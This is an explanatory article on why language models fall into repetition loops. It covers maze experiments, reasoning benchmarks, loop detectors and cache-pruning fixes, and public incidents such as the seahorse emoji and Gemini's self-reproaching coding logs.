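Going back is the most likely option when $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$, which is about 2.3 here. If the model then reaches the same choice again with the same probabilities, greedy decoding will go back every time.

This result combines the two explanations of repetition that earlier sections treated as rivals. A model that does not know the right step spreads the probability over many steps, and greedy decoding produces a loop by always taking the most likely one, which here is going back. A model that knew the right step would give it a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would take it. Plain sampling would remove the loop even without that knowledge, because the model would go back only 30% of the time and ten returns in a row would happen about six times in a million. But the model still would not know the right step, so it would take it only 14%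 of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time.

The proof also implies that the model is uncertain when the loop begins. With five indistinguishable steps, the entropy is about 2.5 bits, compared with 0.9 bits for a model that has learned which step is right.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the forward steps must begin with different tokens, because greedy decoding picks one token at a time, not a whole step. If all five forward steps began with "So", that token would have a probability of 0.7 and would beat going back. Second, the easy step must be common in the training text. Lists of drugs, for example, rarely name a drug twice. If one entry in a hundred were a repeat, repeating would win only when the model gave more than 99 other drugs equal probability, unless copying made the repeated name more likely.

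### A maze with one hard turning

To see whether real networks behave this way, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find their way through a simple maze. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt gives each point a random label and lists all the connections in random order. The model then writes a walk through the maze, one point per token. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

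Only the junction is difficult, because the model has to work out which branch ends at the goal. Everywhere else there is one way forward and the prompt states it. (The figures here are from the 2026 version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained these models after someone pointed out an error in the training code.)

The main model had about 85 million parameters. When the branches were long and decoding was greedy, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of the mazes, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Higher temperatures shortened the loops and raised accuracy to about chance, as one would expect if the model didn't know which branch to take.

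The researchers then added some wrong turns to the training walks so that the model would learn to try different branches. At temperature 1, it now solved 72% of the mazes. Randomness let the model leave the loop but didn't help it find the right path, and its walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the 24.6 a perfect learner would have needed.

With short branches, the same network learned the junction and stopped looping. On a slightly harder version of the short maze, the full-sized network, with twelve layers, never returned from the junction to the start under greedy decoding, but a two-layer network did so about 10 times per walk and a one-layer network about 53 times. According to the proof, a model that hasn't learned the junction should give going back its true probability of 0.3, but the one-layer network gave it 0.53 on average. Small models may therefore loop more readily than the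 proof suggests.

Models also circle when working on real mathematics problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted the failed AIME 2025 answers that kept returning to a step they had already shown to be wrong. For a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with nucleus sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 52% and 38%. Random sampling prevents many verbatim loops, but a model can still repeat the same reasoning in different words.

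### Errors that stay the same

The second mechanism in the paper doesn't require a difficult step. In this version of the maze, the training walk picks a branch at random and follows it to the end. If the goal isn't there, it returns to the start and picks again. All five branches are equally good, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a perfect learner would give each a probability of 0.2.

The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but the errors tended to persist. In 80% of cases, the model's top choice at the junction was the same as on its previous visit, so greedy decoding repeatedly sent it down the same wrong branch. It visited its favourite branch almost 12 times per walk and solved 44% of the mazes.

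Part of the model's preference must have come from something other than copying its own earlier choice. Its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of cases, even though greedy decoding never selects the second choice.

In this case, raising the temperature fixed the loops, so they were almost entirely a decoding artefact. At positive temperatures the model solved about 99% of the mazes, and at temperature 1 its walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 steps against 29.9). A model listing treatments could repeat itself in the same way if it has learned several equally good drugs but gives one of them a slightly higher probability on every line.

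Changing the training text also worked. The researchers lowered the probability of choosing an already-tried branch by 0.1 in the training walks. The model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and solved every maze.

The two mechanisms can combine. In a maze with ten branches, the training walks took the right branch half the time and each of four particular wrong branches 12.5% of the time. Suppose a model can't distinguish the branches until it has tried one and found it wrong. It can then assign that branch its true probability, 0.125, but must divide the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, which gives each about 0.097. The branch it has already found to be wrong is now its most probable choice. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason why greedy decoding solved only 15% of these mazes, compared with 80% at temperature 1.

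### Why a loop gets harder to leave

As with GPT-2's loops, the models' confidence rose as they repeated themselves. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this rise by replacing 0.1% of the training walks with ones that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. Without these walks, the probability of going back stayed near 0.3 (in the version with wrong turnings) no matter how often the model had already gone back, but with them it rose towards 1.

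A rough calculation shows why so few looping examples are enough. An ordinary training walk completes a round from the junction to the start and back with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while a looping example always does. Each completed round therefore makes it more likely that the text is one of the rare looping examples, so an ideal predictor would assign a higher probability to another round.

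| Rounds so far | Chance that the text is a looping example | Probability of going back again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

A model's high confidence late in a loop reflects a correct inference that the text is repetitive, and is unrelated to whether the repeated step is right. Ordinary training data presumably also contains some endlessly repeated text, which could have the same effect.

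In the original version of the maze, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

### What comes before a loop

*Circular Reasoning*, by Duan, Pang and colleagues, looks at the moments before a real model starts to loop. Their LoopBench has 700 problems of seven types, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step. The researchers distinguished loops of digits from loops of whole statements.

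| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat model) | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

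The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the two commercial models at their default settings.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results, but the two kinds of loop behave differently. Within both families of reasoning models in the table, larger models had fewer loops of statements. From Qwen3 8B to 32B, loops of digits rose by slightly more than loops of statements fell, so the total didn't improve. Digit loops are about as common in chat models as in reasoning models, so they probably have little to do with reasoning. Some divisions and roots produce long runs of repeating digits, and once the context is full of them, the model fails to stop.

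Loops of statements build up in a recognisable way. The researchers used the average internal vector of each sentence to sort the sentences into 200 groups of similar meaning. In the answers they show, the text began to cycle through the same few groups well before it repeated any sentence word for word. In this phase the model typically made no progress, producing doubts about its result and then trying again. Words such as "But" and "Wait", where the next-token probabilities are unusually spread out, were more frequent just before a loop than in normal working, and received more of the model's attention. When the verbatim loop began, this spread, measured as entropy, fell almost to zero.

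This order fits the mathematical argument well, with uncertainty coming first and near-certainty coming from the repetition. However, the comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal answers shows only a correlation. The researchers describe the surge of attention to these words as a driver of the loop, but it could equally be a by-product of the model being stuck.

They also built an early warning system. A linear classifier gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ for how much the model's internal state resembles a loop, and a running total adds up the excess over the normal average $r$:

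$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

The scores feed a running total, in which an occasional high score soon fades but a series of them adds up. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a limit for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, typically more than 40 sentences ahead. It also sounded in 24% to 34% of normal answers, so when loops are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 76% and 28%. If 50 of its answers out of 1,000 looped, the alarm would catch 38 of them and interrupt 266 normal answers.

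### Breaking a loop

If repeated text in the context keeps a loop going, hiding that text should end it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small chat models. The key-value cache stores the vectors that attention needs from every earlier token, so they don't have to be recomputed. Deleting a token's entry stops the model from attending to that token but leaves the written text unchanged.

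LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: few different words, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of tokens with a probability above 0.9. If at least two are present and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which normally contain the instructions, and a sparse sample of everything else.

The prompts came from a separate benchmark, also called LoopBench. One task was to extract data from long news texts in a strict format, and the other was to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. Compared with an ordinary cache, LoopGuard reduced looping in Qwen3 1.7B from 100% to 1.3% of cases on the first task and from 93.5% to 2.7% on the second. Llama 3.2 1B improved by about as much. Cutting the cache whether or not there was a loop still left 79.8% of outputs looping, so it mattered which part was removed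 and when.

This is strong evidence that the earlier copies sustain a loop, since LoopGuard adds no knowledge and doesn't change the model's weights. It is weaker evidence about why loops start, because the models kept falling back into repetition and LoopGuard had to intervene almost five times per output on average. The loop tests also didn't check whether the extracted data were correct, and neither task involved solving hard problems.

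Preventing the first repeat is a better test of what a model could have done. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post by the small-model developer Liquid AI, describes a training method that changes only the token at which a loop begins. The *Jais 3* team later applied this method to all six of its models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

On hard mathematics and programming prompts, the method reduced the rate of loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Both models' test scores rose. Liquid AI points out that the training taught them nothing new about mathematics or code, so they must already have been able to reach some of those answers. In the post, Liquid AI doesn't report how many former loops became correct answers and how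 many became wrong ones, which would show how often the models lacked the next step.

### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, many of them distilled. Duan and colleagues found no loops in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1 on the AIME 2025 problems. Comparable rates for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, though there are some results from related tasks.

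Larger models do not always circle less. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the Gemma 4 models three prompts that often caused loops, with reasoning switched on and limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The 26-billion-parameter model failed to finish 34 of 48 answers. Half of the unfinished answers ended in verbatim loops, and in the rest the model was still correcting itself when it reached the limit. The two smallest models finished at least 46 of 48 answers in every setting, perhaps because they accepted a wrong fact sooner.

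A model can also repeat a wrong answer after working out a better one. *Answer Thrashing*, a guide to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes an answer in which the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although its reasoning had led to 405 or 810 mW. The model even wrote, "I keep writing the wrong number!" It usually recovers from such episodes. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4-mini, while recommending programming tools, named one called Repotoire at least ten times and noted several times that it was a duplicate. This is an anecdote, and nobody checked whether the model could name another suitable tool, but it shows that a model can write that an entry is a repeat and still repeat it.

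The best data on a large commercial model of 2026 are about agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call and returns the same result. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so this doesn't prove that looping caused the failures.

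Some of these loops happen because earlier text is missing, not because the model copies it. When a long task overflows the context, the program running the model replaces older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues took 300 such histories from Qwen3-8B and either kept or deleted the record of its latest tool call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. It repeated itself because it lacked information about its own last action, not about the subject of the task.

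They then trained the models to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the share solved hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the share with a loop fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the share solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Escaping its loops seems to have helped the smaller model little, while the larger one could use the steps it saved.

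## Repetition in public chatbots: the seahorse emoji and Gemini's loops

People who use chatbots for everyday tasks also encounter loops. Two incidents from 2025 drew wide attention. In one, chatbots kept trying to produce a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. In the other, Google's Gemini repeatedly insulted itself after failing to fix a program.

### The missing seahorse

Unicode, the international standard for characters in digital text, includes emoji of a horse, a dolphin and several fish, but not a seahorse. When people asked for a seahorse emoji, chatbots often wrote that it existed, produced a different emoji, corrected themselves and tried again. According to *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a website that tested several models for this problem, a user on X drew attention to it in ChatGPT on September 6, 2025.

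In one transcript posted online, a Qwen model tried a parrot, a horse, a coral and the horse again before it wrote that there is no seahorse emoji. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b kept returning to the dolphin emoji in its reasoning, even after writing that the emoji was a dolphin.

The news site Futurism linked ChatGPT's answers to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. But sycophancy would explain one confident wrong answer better than a string of corrections.

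The blogger Theia Vogel looked for the cause inside a model. *llms and the seahorse emoji*, a post on another blog, quotes Vogel's two suggestions for why models treat the emoji as real. Many people also think it exists, so the mistake may be in the training text. Or models may generalise from the many other sea animals in Unicode. (Someone did formally propose a seahorse, but the proposal failed in 2018.)

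Vogel used the logit lens, a method that applies the network's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers. It gives a rough idea of which tokens each layer favours. In the intermediate layers, the model had combined "seahorse" and "emoji" much as it would combine "horse" and "emoji" before writing a real one. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang, of what goes wrong after that. The whole process runs roughly as follows:

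1. The model writes something like "Yes, here it is:", because its weights favour the claim that the emoji exists.
2. The next token should be the emoji, so the layers build a vector that stands for a seahorse and an emoji together.
3. The output step compares this vector with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. None of them stands for a seahorse emoji, so a near match gets the highest logit.
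4. The decoding rule picks that token, and the wrong emoji becomes part of the context.
5. A fish now follows the promise of a seahorse, so a correction becomes likely. The weights still favour the claim that the emoji exists, so the model tries again from step 2.

In a constructed example, vectors have only three numbers, which stand for "horse", "sea" and "emoji". The final vector is (2, 3, 4). For simplicity, each emoji is one token, although many take several in practice.

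| Candidate | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability | Probability if the seahorse emoji existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 9 | (no such token) | 0.83 |
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 7 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Softmax makes the probabilities of all existing tokens add up to 1, so most of the probability that the seahorse would have had goes to the fish. The fish's probability of 0.67 gives no hint that the best match is missing, but the logits do, since the highest is 7 instead of 9. Ma and colleagues hoped to recover this kind of information from the absolute size of logits.

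The logit lens shows that the combined idea is present, but not that the missing token causes the retries. A useful control would be another missing emoji that few people expect to exist, such as one for Mount Kilimanjaro. If models simply answer that it doesn't exist, then a missing token isn't enough to cause a loop, and the false claim in step 1 is necessary too.

### A false belief instead of a gap

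The seahorse case doesn't fit well with the idea of a low-knowledge state. The models have plenty of information about seahorses and emoji, and they can tell that a fish is the wrong answer. Their weights also store a falsehood, which people might call a false belief, and lack only the fact that would correct it.

A model can therefore fall into a loop without being uncertain at the start. It may give "Yes" a very high probability and answer the same way every time, so neither entropy nor repeated questioning would reveal the problem. More learning could fix it, as with any other missing fact. A simple test is to state in the prompt that Unicode has no seahorse emoji. If the model then stopped trying to produce one, the false belief was sustaining the loop.

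Changing the decoding rule can't fix the wrong emoji, because no rule can pick a token that isn't in the vocabulary. A different rule can only change which wrong emoji the model outputs and how soon the attempts end. The error also doesn't depend on the model copying its earlier attempts. If someone deleted them from the context, the model would compute the same vector as on its first attempt, and the token it needs would still be missing.

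The seahorse emoji is only partly comparable to a missing drug name. Suppose a model's weights make it likely to claim that a disease has four approved drugs when it has three. After naming all three, the model can spell out an invented fourth name from ordinary word pieces, and nothing about the name will look wrong. It can't spell a seahorse emoji this way. This may be why a missing drug tends to produce a hallucination, while the missing emoji produces visible failures and retries.

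### Gemini's "infinite looping bug"

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports of Gemini's self-reproach to between June and early August 2025. The best-known case came from a Reddit user who was building a compiler, a program that translates code. Using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, the user left Gemini to fix errors and came back to a long log of failed attempts.

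PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes that log. After its first attempt, Gemini wrote that it was cautiously optimistic. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". After four more it wrote "I am defeated", then made more than 20 further attempts, with steadily bleaker comments. In its last report it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe, all possible and impossible universes, everything and nothing, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

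The order of Gemini's statements resembles the lists in *From Loops to Oops*, where models produced new entries for as long as they could and then repeated old ones. Gemini called itself a disgrace to larger and larger things until nothing larger was left, and then repeated itself. This is a single transcript, though, and a list of insults has no correct answers for a model to run out of.

In *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, a report for Ars Technica, Brodkin (2025) describes another loop that began with "I am a fraud. I am a fake. I am a joke" and continued through numbskull, dunderhead and nitwit. Gemini repeated the same sentence with a different last word each time, so it evidently did not lack vocabulary.

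On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix" in a post on X quoted in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025). He added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". The next day, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Brodkin that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, and that Google had already released updates that addressed it but was still working on a complete fix.

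These statements confirm that the loops were real and that Google regarded them as a fault, but they don't identify a cause. "Infinite looping bug" describes the output, and a "bug" could be a decoding setting, something Gemini learned in training or an error in the surrounding software. Google also didn't explain what its updates changed. Knowing whether a new decoding setting or retraining ended the loops would help narrow down the cause.

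The 86 copies allow a rough estimate of the probabilities. If "I am a disgrace" and its full stop take five tokens, the whole run takes 430. With a probability of 0.99 for every token, plain sampling would complete the run only about 1.3% of the time. For an even chance, each token would need a probability of about 0.998. By then, the earlier copies had probably made further copies almost certain, or a cut-off such as nucleus sampling had excluded every other token. But people post the most extreme outputs they see, and even an outcome with a 1.3% chance will happen somewhere among many sessions.

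Gemini clearly failed at the task before its output got worse, so its failure to find a fix may well have started the decline. That failure doesn't explain why the text turned to self-reproach. Brodkin quotes a Reddit user's guess that the training data included programmers' despairing comments.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) offers better evidence on the tone because it tested models many times. In its main tests, only Google's Gemini and Gemma models showed strong negative emotion in their text, which suggests that something in how Google trained them is responsible. An earlier version of the test gave Gemma 3 27B and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal five puzzles, up to 100 times each. Only about 1% of either model's first responses were highly frustrated, but both models' average frustration scores rose with every turn, so the trend isn't unique to Google's models. These scores measure tone, not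 repetition, so they can't show why an unhappy text turned into a verbatim loop.

### Other loops in deployed products

Ginart and colleagues, who proposed the LZ penalty, include a screenshot of another loop from Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor. They call such loops uncommon in leading services and don't explain this one. At about the same time as the first self-reproach cases, a Cursor user wrote in the bug report *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeats itself forever* that the loops came at random, often in the last few paragraphs of a message. The Phi-4 models looped at a similar point on competition problems, after they had found the answer. Loops that late may have more to do with trouble stopping than with missing knowledge.

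The most informative user report is *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, by a Google employee who was building a coding tool. The employee wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated itself, sometimes endlessly, after it read a folder of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked well with the same instructions and tools, so the tools alone probably didn't cause the repetition. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model's weights from that of its decoding settings, because both changed together.

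Newer models loop too. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the April 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had written the word "are" about a thousand times while reasoning. Cursor replied that this was a known issue. *AntiGravity producing repeated hallucination loops and stopping execution after recent app update* describes similar runs of "his his his" and "hooks hooks hooks" in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The repeated "are" doesn't seem to stand in for any particular missing fact, although the loop may have started just after something the model couldn't work out.

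Google's August 2025 updates didn't end looping in its models either. In *Gemini 3 "I should always be" derailment*, a user posted output from Gemini 3.0 Pro that had turned into a long series of instructions, most beginning with "If you". *Gemini 3.5 Flash Constantly Repeating itself*, from 2026, reports loops in several parts of Antigravity. That user suspected a recent model update or a frequency-penalty setting but couldn't check. Neither report mentions self-reproach, so that problem may have become rarer.

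Cursor now has a detector that interrupts looping output, but it can also stop correct text. *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a model that was writing an internet address in binary, which required at least 80 zeros in a row. The detector cut it off partway.

Reports like these show that loops reach paying users and that some follow a failed task. They can't show whether a loop came from a lack of knowledge or from decoding, because outsiders can't see the logits, don't know all the settings and usually can't reproduce the loop. They also can't reliably show how often loops occur, because people don't file bug reports about answers that end normally.

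### A loop that researchers could repeat

The Gemma 4 loops, from 2026, are better documented because anyone can download these models and run them with fixed settings. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the models for eight lists, including the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, the original Pokémon and the constellations. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, which fix the random draws, and with reasoning both on and off.

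| Model | Loops in 64 answers with reasoning | Loops in 64 answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 1 |

The 31B model looped in five of its eight answers about *The Wire* when it used reasoning and in none when it didn't. Its weights were the same in both cases, so a gap in its knowledge can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning, the model kept questioning an episode title and starting again, much as chatbots did with the seahorse emoji, while without reasoning it could write a doubtful title and continue.

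Other results do point to missing knowledge. In a second round with new seeds, the unedited models looped in 46 of 256 answers to reworded versions of four earlier prompts. They never looped in 128 answers that listed the US states or the chemical elements. There are 118 elements and only 88 constellations, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The models' familiarity with the lists might, but the comparison has only two control lists, and the researchers chose the other four prompts because they had already caused loops.

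Small changes to the weights reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 without adding any facts. In the E4B model, loops fell from 18 to 2 in 96 answers, but on lists with a fixed membership, the share of correct entries it found rose only from 88.2% to 89.3%. If loops had kept the model from listing many facts it had stored, that share would probably have risen more, although some of the loops may have been on lists that this measure left out.

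Lazaridis and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B with Liquid AI's method for preventing loops. Before training, 181 of 400 answers contained repeated passages by Liquid AI's measure. Afterwards none did, but the answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the length limit. Google's updates could likewise have stopped Gemini from repeating "I am a disgrace" without making it any better at fixing the compiler.
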